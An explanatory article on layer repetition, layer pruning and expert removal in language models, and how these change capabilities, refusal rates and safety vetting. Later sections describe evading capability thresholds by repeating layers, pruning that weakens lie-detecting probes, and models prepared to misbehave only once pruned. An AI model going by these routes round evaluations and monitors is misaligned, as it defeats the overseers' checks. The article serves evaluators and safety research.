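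KT, a South Korean telecoms company, put more effort into choosing which layers to copy. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (KT Tech. Innovation Group, 2026) describes training a 32-layer model with 8 billion parameters, then using cosine similarity to measure how much each layer changed the state passing through it. Cosine similarity is 1 if the states before and after a layer point in the same direction, and it was close to 1 from layer 7 to layer 29. KT says it duplicated that whole range, although the model grew by only 16 layers, to 48 layers and 11.5 billion parameters. Gahtan and colleagues found that high similarity is weak evidence that a layer does little, but KT also tested the enlarged model before training it.

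| Test (score in per cent) | 8B parent | After copying, no training | After 100 billion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 51.9 | 52.1 | 62.6 |
| HellaSwag | 75.0 | 74.4 | 79.4 |
| KMMLU (Korean exam questions) | 29.4 | 29.6 | 47.7 |
| HAERAE (Korean language and culture) | 56.2 | 56.8 | 78.2 |
| GSM8K | 14.5 | 12.9 | 49.2 |

SOLAR's initial drop is evidently avoidable. Four of the five scores moved by less than one point, and only mathematics clearly fell, as it also did first when Gromov and colleagues removed layers. Even where the scores barely changed, the two models may have got different questions right. The large gains in the last column came after training on text that KT had selected for quality and, in part, for Korean and scientific content, so they can't be credited to depth alone.

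### Running layers twice with no training

The hobbyists' experiments began in November 2023, when a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face called Alpindale released Goliath 120B, which combines two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 70B, Xwin and Euryale. Its first 16 layers come from Xwin and the next 16 from Euryale, starting at Euryale's layer 8. The rest of the model continues to alternate between overlapping stretches of the two. Goliath has 137 layers, compared with 80 in each of the original models.

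In *LLM Neuroanatomy*, David Noel Ng (2026) recalls that he found Goliath's performance decent but was astonished that it worked at all, because in ordinary training no layer receives the output of a later one. Ng had also noticed that language models could answer questions written in Base64, which encodes text as unreadable strings of letters and digits. He guessed that the early layers convert any input into a common internal form, the middle layers reason in that form, and the late layers convert the result back into text. If so, running the middle layers twice might improve the reasoning.

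To find out, Ng described each variant by a pair $(i, j)$, numbering the layers from 0. The model runs layers 0 to $j-1$, jumps back to layer $i$, and continues to the end. For a nine-layer model, the pair (2, 7) gives

$$0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6,\ 2, 3, 4, 5, 6,\ 7, 8.$$

A model with $N$ layers has $N(N+1)/2$ such variants, which is 3,240 for the 80-layer Qwen2-72B from the Chinese company Alibaba. Running full benchmarks on all of them would have taken years, so Ng used two short tests that ran in minutes on a pair of gaming graphics cards. In one, the model answered arithmetic questions, such as the cube root of 74,088,893,247, without writing out any steps, and got partial credit for answers that were nearly right. In the other, it read about a social situation and estimated how strongly a person in it would feel various emotions.

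The best variant was (45, 52), which runs layers 45 to 51 twice. This adds seven layers and raises the parameter count from 72 to 78 billion without changing any weights. Ng applied it to a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B and called the result RYS-XLarge, for "repeat yourself". The fine-tuned model's scores below come from its model card, MaziyarPanahi's *calme 2.1 qwen2 72b*.

| Test | Parent | RYS-XLarge | Change in points |
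| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 81.63 | 79.96 | −1.67 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 57.33 | 58.77 | +1.44 |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 36.03 | 38.97 | +2.94 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.45 | 17.90 | +0.45 |
| MuSR (reasoning over long stories) | 20.15 | 23.72 | +3.57 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 49.05 | 49.20 | +0.15 |
| Average | 43.61 | 44.75 | +1.14 |

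Ng gives the gains as percentages of the parent's score, which makes them look larger. His 17.72 per cent improvement on MuSR is a rise of 3.57 points. The result is still hard to dismiss as luck in the search, because Ng used none of these six tests to choose the variant. But the smallest gains could easily be noise, and the table gives no margins of error.

RYS-XLarge reached first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. Other developers then fine-tuned it, and by early 2026 its descendants held the top four places, with average scores of 50.8 to 52.1. One of them, dfurman's *CalmeRys 78B Orpo v0.1*, came from further training on only 1,500 examples. These descendants score at least six points above RYS-XLarge, while repeating layers had added about one point, so most of their lead came from something other than repetition. Ng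 says that some entrants to the leaderboard were training on the test questions, which makes any ranking on it weak evidence.

### Too short, too long, or in the wrong place

Most repetitions do not help. Ng first tried repeating single middle layers of Qwen2-72B several times, and the model almost always got worse, often by a lot. Repeating the first layers or almost any of the last 20 damaged its arithmetic, but repeating any of the last ten hardly affected its performance on the questions about emotions.

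The length of the block can matter as much as its position. In GLM-4.7, a newer Chinese model, Ng tried repeating blocks that began at layer 35. Short blocks gave no improvement or made arithmetic worse. Gains appeared when the block ended at position 43 and disappeared soon after position 46. The emotion questions showed no such pattern, so a block that improves one skill may do nothing for another.

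Ng also chatted with many of the variants. Some fell into endless loops. One wrote that it wanted to act like cowboys, then produced pages of "hahaha" mixed with cowboy references. These are anecdotes, but they show how much a model's behaviour can change when only the order of its layers is altered.

### Tests on newer models

Ng repeated the search on Qwen3.5-27B, a 64-layer model from 2026, and reported the results in *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026). He scanned single blocks, tested about 3,000 combinations of several blocks, and trained a program to rank two million more. He then tested the 397 most promising variants on two larger question sets, one with 120 arithmetic questions and the other with 139 emotion questions. Scores on both sets run from 0 to 1.

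| Layers repeated once | Extra layers | Change in arithmetic | Change in emotion questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33 | 1 | +0.018 | +0.095 |
| 31 to 33 | 3 | +0.021 | +0.097 |
| 30 to 34 | 5 | +0.028 | +0.098 |
| 26 to 33 | 8 | +0.028 | +0.101 |

These four offered the best trade-off between score and size, and the elaborate combinations did not score higher at the same size. In realberkeaslan's forum thread about the post, Ng added that repeating the same block more than once does not help.

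The size of the gains depends heavily on the questions. In an earlier sweep with 16 questions of each kind, repeating any single layer, including layer 33, raised the emotion score by at most 0.013. On the larger set, repeating layer 33 raised it by 0.095. Arithmetic gains were smaller on the larger set. The best single block in the first scan had raised the arithmetic score by 0.12 on 16 questions, but none of the four variants in the table raised it by more than 0.03 on 120. *LLM Neuroanatomy II* scores the Qwen3.5 variants only on these two skills, so it doesn't show whether they improve at anything else.

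Other hobbyists report larger effects. In *LLM Circuit Finder*, xlayn repeated layers 12 to 14 of Devstral-24B, a programming model, and its score on a logical deduction test rose from 0.22 to 0.76. Such a large jump suggests that the original model may already have been able to solve many of the problems but failed to answer in the expected form.

Repeating layers can also fail in every case, as it did in Lys and colleagues' experiments with a small Gemma 2 model. Ng likewise never found a block in small models that improved several skills at once when repeated. He suspects that the reading, reasoning and writing stages overlap more in small models than in large ones.

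### Why repetition might help

Ng proposes that training organizes the middle layers into circuits, each a sequence of steps that only works as a whole. On this account, repeating one step is useless, but repeating the full sequence lets the model refine its own result. The sharp boundaries in GLM-4.7 fit this explanation, but the results for Qwen3.5-27B do not fit it well. Ng takes the table as evidence of a small core circuit around layers 30 to 34. However, repeating layer 33 alone gave 94 per cent of the best gain on the emotion questions, so any such circuit is not indivisible.

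He also compared the model's internal states for a factual sentence and a line of poetry, each in English and Chinese. In the middle layers, a sentence and its translation had more similar states than two different sentences in the same language. The comparison used only four sentences, so it is suggestive at best. It could explain why the model still works after jumping back to an earlier layer, since the states on both sides of the jump share a format, but it doesn't explain why the jump improves performance.

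Repeating a layer might instead amplify its effect. A layer that makes a small contribution adds roughly the same thing on its second pass, so running it twice is much like doubling its output. On this view, training left some layers with slightly too little influence on the answer, and the second pass increases that influence without doing extra reasoning. This would explain why repeating one layer can be enough and why further repeats overshoot. An engineer could easily test this by doubling the output of layer 33 without running it again and checking whether the score rises by the same amount.

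Repeating layers might instead help by undoing some of the harm done by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model to be a polite and cautious assistant can make it worse at reasoning. If the repeated layers contain the mechanism responsible, running them twice might disrupt it and restore some of the lost ability. RYS-XLarge did get better at reasoning and worse at following instructions, but a fall of 1.67 points on one test is very weak evidence. If this explanation is right, models without such fine-tuning should gain nothing from repetition. KT's enlarged model fits this, since it was only pretrained and copying layers alone did not improve it much. However, KT was not searching for the block that would help most.

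The crude join probably hides part of the benefit, whatever that benefit is. Averaging the repeated states removed the damage in the Gemma 2 experiments, and Ng expects that fine-tuning just the two layers at the join would raise the scores further.

### What repetition does to a vetting

A model made by depth up-scaling and further training almost certainly needs its own vetting. Upstage trained SOLAR's 48 layers, then fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, trained it to prefer some answers over others, and averaged the weights of several versions to get SOLAR 10.7B-Instruct. Tests of Mistral 7B can't be used to predict how that model behaves.

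Repetition without training is harder to detect, because the usual way of identifying a vetted model can fail. In Ng's experiments, the software ran the same stored layers again instead of storing a second copy. A checksum, a short code that changes if any part of a file does, would therefore show that the weights file is identical to the vetted one. Only the instructions for the order of the layers have changed, so a vetting record has to include that order as well as the weights.

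Some evidence about the original model still applies to the deeper one. Repeating layers involves no training on new text, so statements about the training data remain true. If the developer kept documents on a dangerous subject out of pretraining, the deeper model has not learned from them either.

A finding that the parent lacks some ability is much less secure. Suppose an evaluator clears any model that scores below 37 on the MATH test. The evaluator would clear RYS-XLarge's parent, which scored 36.0, but not RYS-XLarge, which scored 39.0. No training took place in between, so a rule based on training compute would not detect the change. The average gain in Ng's table is small enough that a reasonable margin below the limit would cover it. The Devstral result, if it holds up, would require a far larger margin. Somebody who wanted a dangerous skill could also choose which layers to repeat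 by testing for that skill, and would probably improve it more than Ng improved scores on benchmarks he had not used in his search.

Evaluators can run the same search. It took Ng days on consumer hardware, which is little compute next to the fine-tuning a determined attacker might try. For a model whose weights will be public, evaluators could repeat different blocks of layers and test each version on the relevant skill. This would show whether the parent's low score reflects a real limit.

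There is little evidence on how repeating layers affects refusals. SOLAR and Mi:dm 2.0 were built from pretrained models that had not yet been trained as assistants, so there was no earlier refusal rate to preserve, and their developers had to teach refusals afterwards. RYS-XLarge was built from a finished assistant. Its only score to fall on the six leaderboard tests was IFEval, which comes closest of the six to measuring what fine-tuning had taught the parent. But IFEval checks whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit, not whether the model refuses harmful requests. TruthfulQA, on which SOLAR gained about three points over Mistral 7B, does not measure refusals either, since it tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

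Nobody appears to have published refusal rates for RYS-XLarge and its parent, on harmful or harmless prompts, or compared how well the two resist jailbreaks. There is reason to expect a difference, because *Localizing Safety Alignment* traced refusals partly to blocks in the middle of the network, where repetition also has its largest effects. The model may refuse more, including requests it should answer, if repeating such a block strengthens the block's contribution, or refuse less if repetition disrupts it. Both models can be downloaded, so anyone could check by running the same harmful and harmless prompts through each.

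## Removing layers from four small models: what happened to skills and refusals

There is much more evidence on refusals for pruned models than for models with repeated layers. Engineers often prune a model to fit it on a phone or laptop. Companies with large budgets sometimes retrain the pruned model on billions of tokens, or remove experts instead of layers. The cheap method is to delete a few layers and repair the remaining model with a short training run.

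### Choosing layers by Block Influence

To decide which layers to delete, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, proposed a score called Block Influence. They run sample text through the model and compare the state $x_i$ that enters layer $i$ with the state $x_{i+1}$ that leaves it, averaging over all the tokens:

$$\text{BI}_i = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{x_i \cdot x_{i+1}}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_{i+1}\rVert}$$

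The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two states. Suppose a state enters as (3, 4) and leaves as (4, 3). The top of the fraction is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 and the layer scores 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. The engineer deletes the layers with the lowest scores. Gromov and colleagues' angle measures nearly the same thing, but they apply it to a run of consecutive layers. Block Influence is calculated for each layer separately, so the deleted layers can come from different parts of the network.

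The score doesn't depend on the length of the vectors. A layer that turned (3, 4) into (6, 8) would score zero, even though everything later layers add would then count for half as much. Low scores are also partly expected in a network with residual connections. *FoldGPT* (2024) found similarities above 0.9 for most middle layers in the models it examined. It also found less to remove in smaller models. TinyLlama, with about a billion parameters, had no run of more than two layers that met a looser threshold of 0.8.

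Men and colleagues deleted layers holding 27 per cent of the weights of Llama 2 7B, without healing. The model kept 86 per cent of its average score over 13 tests, and its score on the MMLU exam questions fell only from 45.4 to 44.0. But its score for summarizing news articles, the only test that required it to write rather than choose between given answers, fell from 19.4 to 0.67. Llama 2 13B lost much less of its summarizing score after a similar cut, falling from 23.5 to 17.6. As Men and colleagues deleted more layers, MMLU scores dropped sharply at a particular layer instead of declining smoothly, so a model that does well after a light cut may do badly after a slightly heavier one.

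### Four models and six abilities

Most early work on layer pruning tested the knowledge of pretrained models, so it could not show what happens to an assistant's refusals. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) pruned four small assistants and tested each before pruning, after pruning and after healing. They ranked the layers by Block Influence and never removed the first one.

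| Model | Parameters (billions) | Layers | Layers removed (counting from 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24 | 16 | 12, 13 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.54 | 28 | 13 to 16, 24 to 26 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 1.71 | 24 | 6, 20 to 22 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 1.48 | 16 | 8, 13 |

They set the size of each cut by hand so that abilities would be damaged but still measurable. They removed two of Llama's 16 layers, because removing four had left five of the six abilities at the level of guessing. Because the cuts were chosen this way, the results cannot show which model family withstands pruning best.

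A small model needs these six abilities when it works as an agent. For structured output, the model had to write data in JSON, a format that other programs can read. For function calling, or tool use, it had to name the right software function and fill in its arguments. IFEval tested instruction following, GSM8K tested school mathematics, and MMLU tested knowledge. Dhoka and colleagues tested safety with XSTest, using 100 unsafe prompts and 100 harmless ones that sound unsafe. The table gives the share of its parent's score that each pruned model kept before any healing.

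| Ability (per cent of parent's score) | Llama | Qwen | SmolLM2 | OLMo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function calling | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 7 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Structured output | 6 | 4 | 21 | 49 |
| Instruction following | 43 | 20 | 33 | 66 |
| Safety | 75 | 80 | 77 | 85 |
| Knowledge | 76 | 57 | 87 | 72 |

Tool use and mathematics collapsed in every family. Lighter cuts also hurt mathematics. After losing a single layer, Llama kept only 35 per cent of its mathematics but at least 75 per cent of everything else. Removing four of Qwen's 28 layers reduced both mathematics and tool use to about zero.

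The last two rows look reassuring mainly because guessing earns points. On four-option questions a model that has forgotten everything still scores about 0.25, and on the safety test a model that refuses everything, or nothing, scores 0.5. Dhoka and colleagues therefore subtract the guessing score $\kappa$ from both sides of the comparison:

$$\text{corrected share} = \frac{\text{pruned score} - \kappa}{\text{parent's score} - \kappa}$$

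Qwen's safety score fell from 0.73 to about 0.58, or 80 per cent of its parent's score. The corrected figure is (0.58 − 0.5)/(0.73 − 0.5), a little over a third. Corrected figures for safety range from 29 to 64 per cent. Llama retains none of its knowledge after correction, although it had little to lose, since its parent scored only 0.32 on these questions. Before correction, abilities appeared to fail in almost the same order in all four families. With corrected scores, tool use and mathematics still collapse, but the families agree only moderately on the order of the rest.

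A model that scores zero for tool use may still understand what a tool is for. After the cut, Llama produced readable JSON for only 10 per cent of the prompts that asked for it, and Qwen for 16 per cent. Most of their failures were formatting errors, which healing can repair quickly.

### What healing brings back

Dhoka and colleagues healed the models with text from six pools, one for each ability except knowledge, plus a general pool. The unpruned parent wrote the answers, so this was a form of distillation. For skills that a program can check, they kept only answers that passed the check, such as valid JSON or a correct final number.

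In the standard recipe, they trained LoRA adapters, small matrices added to the existing ones, in every remaining layer. A layer's matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, and training changes only the thin matrices $B$ and $A$. They also tried fully training just the last three layers. That did about as well on Llama, but on the other three families it lost 5 to 18 percentage points of the parent's average performance with the same data.

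The researchers compared three ways of dividing a budget of one million tokens for healing, or retraining after pruning. One gave every data pool an equal share. Another gave more to the abilities that pruning had damaged most. The third used a planner that ran 21 short healing trials and calculated which mixture should restore the most ability. Those trials used 3.48 million tokens. When the same number of tokens was added to the equal-share budget, equal shares did as well as the planner or better in every family.

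| Share of parent's score after healing with equal shares (per cent) | Llama | Qwen | SmolLM2 | OLMo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function calling, 1 million tokens | 88 | 54 | 93 | 97 |
| Mathematics, 1 million tokens | 38 | 21 | 15 | 21 |
| Mathematics, 4.48 million tokens | 58 | 29 | 34 | 37 |

Tool use recovered quickly and mathematics slowly. The figures probably overstate how well healing works, because the training text resembled the tests. The mathematics training text, for example, came from GSM8K's own training questions.

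The speed of recovery matters when testing a pruned model for dangerous skills. An evaluator testing Llama just after the cut would have concluded that it could not use tools at all. Training on a million tokens restored nearly nine tenths of that skill. This takes at most a few hundred training steps, which the researchers mostly ran on laptop graphics cards for Llama and Qwen. A skill missing after pruning may therefore be very easy to recover, and the parent model's results are a better guide to what the pruned model could do after more training.

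### The two refusal rates

Pruning made all four models refuse fewer unsafe prompts, with refusal rates falling from between 66 and 97 per cent to between 29 and 51 per cent. The effect of healing then depended on the text used, most clearly in Qwen.

Qwen's parent model refused 97 per cent of unsafe prompts but also 51 per cent of harmless ones. Healing with equal shares included the safety pool, whose answers the parent had written, so the healed model also learned to refuse harmless prompts. The planner used nothing from the safety pool because it was designed to maximize the total of the predicted scores, and safety text did not raise that total enough to be included.

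| Version of Qwen | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Combined safety score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parent | 97% | 51% | 0.73 |
| Healed, equal shares | about 99% | 59% | 0.70 |
| Healed, shares by damage | about 68% | 9% | 0.80 |
| Healed, planner's mixture | 50% | 6% | 0.72 |

(The rates marked "about" follow from the published scores and the rates for harmless prompts. All three healed versions had one million tokens.)

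The combined score averages the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. It is (0.97 + 0.49)/2 = 0.73 for the parent and (0.50 + 0.94)/2 = 0.72 for the planner's version. The planner's version had stopped refusing almost half of the unsafe prompts, but its score fell by only 0.01 because it had also stopped refusing almost half of the harmless ones. The version with the best score of the four answered about a third of the unsafe prompts.

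SmolLM2 behaved similarly. With equal shares it refused 75 per cent of unsafe prompts and 21 per cent of harmless ones, and with a variant of the planner it refused 43 and 8 per cent. Which version is better depends on the use. A cooking assistant has little reason to refuse half of all harmless questions about knives. But if somebody approved Qwen for a use because it refused 97 per cent of unsafe prompts, that approval is not useful evidence about a version that refuses 50 per cent, even if both have the same safety score.

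These refusal rates come from a program that counted an answer as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of 27 phrases. An early version missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe, which Llama uses, so Dhoka and colleagues corrected it and rescored everything. The corrected program matched a human reader's judgement on 92 per cent of 240 answers. But it counts every other answer as compliance, including gibberish, which a model that can no longer write valid JSON may well produce. The fall in refusals is far too large to be noise in a sample of 100 prompts, but it does not show that the pruned models gave useful help with anything harmful, which Dhoka and colleagues did not assess.

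*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) comes closer to an answer, using a different kind of model. The Ouro models pass text through the same stack of layers four times. An operator can save computation by stopping earlier, which resembles removing layers but leaves all the weights in place. The researchers discarded unreadable answers, then judged whether the rest gave real help. With fewer passes, Ouro-1.4B solved 70.0 per cent of the school mathematics problems, compared with 78.3 per cent with all four, but it helped with 23.6 per cent of harmful requests instead of 7.9 per cent. The model mostly kept its mathematical ability while its refusals weakened, which is nearly the reverse of what a reader would expect from the retention figures of the four pruned models.

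### Bigger models and other kinds of pruning

Dhoka and colleagues tested only models with fewer than two billion parameters, in English, with one method of choosing which layers to remove. Most of the broader tests on models with seven or eight billion parameters use a different kind of pruning, which sets individual weights to zero where they seem unimportant. Two common methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, can remove half of a model's weights while leaving all of its layers in place.

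von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, compared pruning, distillation and storing weights at lower precision (quantization) on more than 40 sets of tests. Their results for Wanda show how badly skill predicts safety. With half its weights gone, Llama 3.1 8B kept 84 per cent of its knowledge score and only 40 per cent of its reasoning score, but its safety score was 101 per cent of the parent's. Qwen2.5 7B kept 90 per cent of its knowledge and 79 per cent of its reasoning, and its safety score fell to 77 per cent. Across 17 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between retained skill and retained safety was −0.04, where 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together and 0 that they are unrelated.

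Seventeen combinations, all from two models, are too few to rule out a modest link. But the two cases above are enough to support the practical advice from von Rad and colleagues to test safety directly instead of inferring it from accuracy. Their finding that Llama's safety held up seems to conflict with the fall in refusals that Dhoka and colleagues saw in its smaller relative. The two studies differ in model size and kind of pruning, and either difference could be the reason, as could the scoring. The safety score in *UNICOMP* combines resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse and willingness to answer harmless prompts, so it could also mask a shift like Qwen's.

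Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found more uniform results in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*. They pruned three models in six ways each, and all 18 pruned versions scored lower than the original models on an overall measure of ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness. They did not measure refusals, and they did not test removing whole layers or other large parts, because this does so much damage without retraining.

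The two groups' individual scores contradict each other, even though both groups took their tests from the TrustLLM collection. Both also used Wanda to prune Llama 3.1 8B, keeping two of every four neighbouring weights. The model's fairness score fell by about 6 per cent in von Rad and colleagues' results but doubled, from 36 to 72 per cent, in Lin and colleagues' results, where the ethics score fell from 81 to 60. It seems unlikely that such crude pruning made the model twice as fair.

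An older study, *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), suggests what may have happened. It pruned Llama 2 models and scored their text for toxicity and for disrespect towards social groups. With the crudest method and heavy pruning, both scores dropped almost to zero, because the output was no longer English and the scoring programs detected nothing offensive in it. With the other pruning methods, the models' bias on multiple-choice questions stayed the same or grew. Broken text counts as harmless on a toxicity test and as compliance on a test that searches for refusal phrases, so a safety evaluation of a pruned model has to check first that the model still writes sentences.

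### Pruning that makes a model refuse more

Removing weights can also increase refusals, depending on which weights are chosen. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that were much more active when a model wrote unsafe answers than when it wrote safe ones, and set roughly 3 per cent of all weights to zero in small steps, without any training. On a set of harmful requests, Mistral 7B's refusal rate rose from 55.7 to 93.2 per cent, and its share of unsafe answers fell from 22.8 to 1.2 per cent.

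However, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 22.7 to 46.0 per cent, and the general quality of the model's conversation, as scored by another model, fell from 8.1 to 7.1. Removing 3 per cent in a single step lowered quality much further, to 2.7, and 11.2 per cent of answers were still unsafe. The results were better on Mistral Small, a larger model, where unsafe answers fell from 15.8 to 3.8 per cent and refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 16.3 to 24.3 per cent.

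After pruning, the model was less likely to begin its answers unsafely and more likely to refuse. Its ability to predict the words of harmful requests hardly changed, so Si and colleagues do not think it understands such requests any less well.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, got a comparable effect by removing only 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of a model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with eight billion parameters. The models then gave far fewer harmful answers, even under jailbreaks, and lost little general ability. The weights they identified from requests for malware also mattered for hate speech and physical harm, so different kinds of harmful answer evidently depend on some of the same weights.

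These models became more cautious overall, refusing more harmless questions about money, for example. Instruction following suffered more than any other skill. When Orgad and colleagues also disabled refusals, the models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text instead of a usable answer, so the improvement did not come only from refusing more. However, a little training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, because the pruning had left the underlying knowledge in place. Vetting that relies on such pruning can therefore support only much weaker claims about a copy that other people can train than about the model as it stands.

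Deleting layers for efficiency lowered refusals in four model families, while deleting weights chosen because they contributed to unsafe answers raised them. A buyer therefore cannot even tell from the label "pruned" whether a model now refuses more or less often.

### How much of the network refusals depend on

Could an engineer prune around the parts that matter for refusals? Several studies suggest these parts are few. According to *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Wei and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the regions critical for safety make up about 3 per cent of a model's weights. Other researchers found that refusal depends heavily on a single direction in a model's internal states, although a later group argued that several directions are involved.

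In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, most of the refusal behaviour depended on several groups of layers working together, although the paper's headline finding is that refusals sit mainly in the feed-forward parts of middle layers. The researchers took 100 harmful prompts that a safety-trained model refused and its counterpart without safety training answered, then copied weights from the first model into the second. Copying all the feed-forward weights produced 61 refusals, while copying all the attention weights produced 8. Within the feed-forward weights, layers 8 to 11 had the largest effect of any group of four layers, but produced only 13 refusals on their own.

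Copying six of the seven groups produced 64 refusals, three more than copying all seven, so the groups' effects did not simply add up, either. Copying the full set of feed-forward weights also caused 33 refusals on 100 harmless prompts, so the same parts contribute to both wanted and unwanted refusals.

Dhoka and colleagues' results give another reason for doubt. Their Qwen model has 28 layers, as does the Qwen-based model in this experiment, and their cut left layers 8 to 11 in place. Refusals of unsafe prompts still fell from 97 per cent to 51 per cent or less. The models differ, and the important layers may be elsewhere in the smaller one. But after a model recognizes an unsafe request, later layers still have to turn that recognition into the words of a refusal, and removing some of those layers can stop the model from refusing.

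Keeping the parts of a model that matter for refusals does seem to help. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that decides for each prompt which parts of the network to skip, and keeps those parts when a prompt looks like an attempt to get round the model's safeguards. With 30 per cent pruning, refusal rates on such prompts were up to 50 per cent higher than with the ordinary version of the method, for the same amount of computation. Both models in this comparison were pruned, so the result does not show that the better one refuses as often as the unpruned model.

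Another approach is to change the model before anybody prunes it. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) fine-tuned four models while gradually switching off the neurons that refusals depended on most, so the rest of the network had to learn to refuse without them. At the end they switched those neurons back on, so that more of the network supported refusals.

They then attacked the models by removing the neurons that now seemed most important for safety, and scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (no use to the person asking) to 1. For Llama 3 8B, the score after the attack was 0.81 without the new training and 0.11 with it. Llama 3.2 3B improved less, from 0.74 to 0.33. The models also resisted ordinary jailbreaks better, although the training had not aimed at this, and refusals of harmless prompts hardly rose. That last result may be too favourable because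 the training included 150 prompts from the same test set.

These experiments test deliberate attacks that target individual neurons. They make it plausible that such a model would also keep more of its refusals when somebody deletes whole layers to save memory, but removing a layer takes out thousands of neurons at once, important or not, and nobody has reported whether the refusals survive that. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also exclude attackers who fine-tune the model. Healing is fine-tuning, and it can reset the refusal rate whatever the pruning has left, as the two versions of Qwen show.

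### Monitors, and behaviour that waits for pruning

White-box vetting sometimes uses a probe, a small program trained to tell from a model's internal states whether a statement the model has just read is true. Researchers hope probes can catch a model that knowingly writes something false. In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) removed half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with the pruning method Wanda and trained new probes on the pruned model. The new probes were less accurate than probes for the original model on every set of statements tested. Pruning had weakened the signal that probes rely on, so recalibrating a probe would not fully restore its accuracy. Choosing more carefully how much to prune from each layer recovered part of the lost accuracy.

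All of these studies looked at accidental damage or at pruning meant to improve safety. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) showed that somebody can also prepare a released model so that unwanted behaviour appears only after a user prunes it. Even a faultless vetting of the full model would miss that behaviour.

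## REAP: removing experts from mixture-of-experts models

Deleting an expert from a mixture-of-experts model directly changes the computation only for the tokens that the router would have sent to that expert, whereas deleting a layer changes it for every token. Experts take up most of the model's memory. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, they hold 116 of the 122 billion parameters, according to *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026). Deleting experts saves memory but little time, because the router still picks the same number of experts for each token.

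The standard method is REAP (router-weighted expert activation pruning), which researchers at the chip company Cerebras and the University of Calgary released in October 2025.

### Scoring an expert

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, run sample text, called calibration text, through the model. Whenever the router sends a token $x$ to expert $j$, they record the weight $g_j(x)$ that the router gives the expert's output and the length $\lVert f_j(x)\rVert$ of that output. The expert's score is the average product of the two over $X_j$, the set of tokens it received:

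$$S_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} g_j(x)\,\lVert f_j(x)\rVert$$

They then delete the lowest-scoring experts in each layer, without retraining. Suppose a layer has three experts, the router picks two for each token, and the calibration text has four tokens. The middle columns give the router's weights.

| Expert | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Output length | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
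| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.65 × 10 = 6.5 |
| B | not used | not used | not used | 0.5 | 12 | 0.5 × 12 = 6.0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | not used | 5 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 |

REAP deletes C, although the router used it for three of the four tokens. A method that counted uses would delete B instead. Lasby and colleagues average only over the tokens an expert received, to protect specialists like B that the router rarely uses but that contribute a lot when it does. However, REAP keeps B only because token 4 was in the calibration text.

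REAP also scores each expert on its own, though experts work in groups. Suppose two experts each contribute 1 to the layer's output, and damage grows with the square of the missing output. If they always process different tokens, the total damage from deleting both is 1² + 1² = 2. If they always process the same token, it is (1 + 1)² = 4. Tseng and colleagues' method, HOPE, accounts for this overlap between pairs. With half the experts removed, it beat REAP in every test on a hard programming benchmark, by 2.8 points on average.

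### Deleting experts or merging them

Engineers can also merge similar experts by averaging their weights. (Merging whole models is a different operation with different results.) Earlier comparisons had favoured merging, mostly on multiple-choice tests. Lasby and colleagues argue that merging adds an error that deletion avoids. If a token uses experts $i$ and $j$, their joint contribution is

$$g_i f_i + g_j f_j = (g_i+g_j)\,\bigl[\,r f_i + (1-r) f_j\,\bigr], \qquad r = \frac{g_i}{g_i+g_j}.$$

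The router can choose a different $r$ for every token. The merging methods they examined replace both experts with one and give it the combined weight $g_i+g_j$. If the merged expert outputs a fixed mixture, $\alpha f_i + (1-\alpha) f_j$, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(g_i+g_j)^2\,(r-\alpha)^2\,\lVert f_i-f_j\rVert^2\right].$$

No choice of α makes this zero if the two experts differ and the router varies how it mixes them. The formula is a simplification, because averaging two experts' weights doesn't exactly average their outputs.

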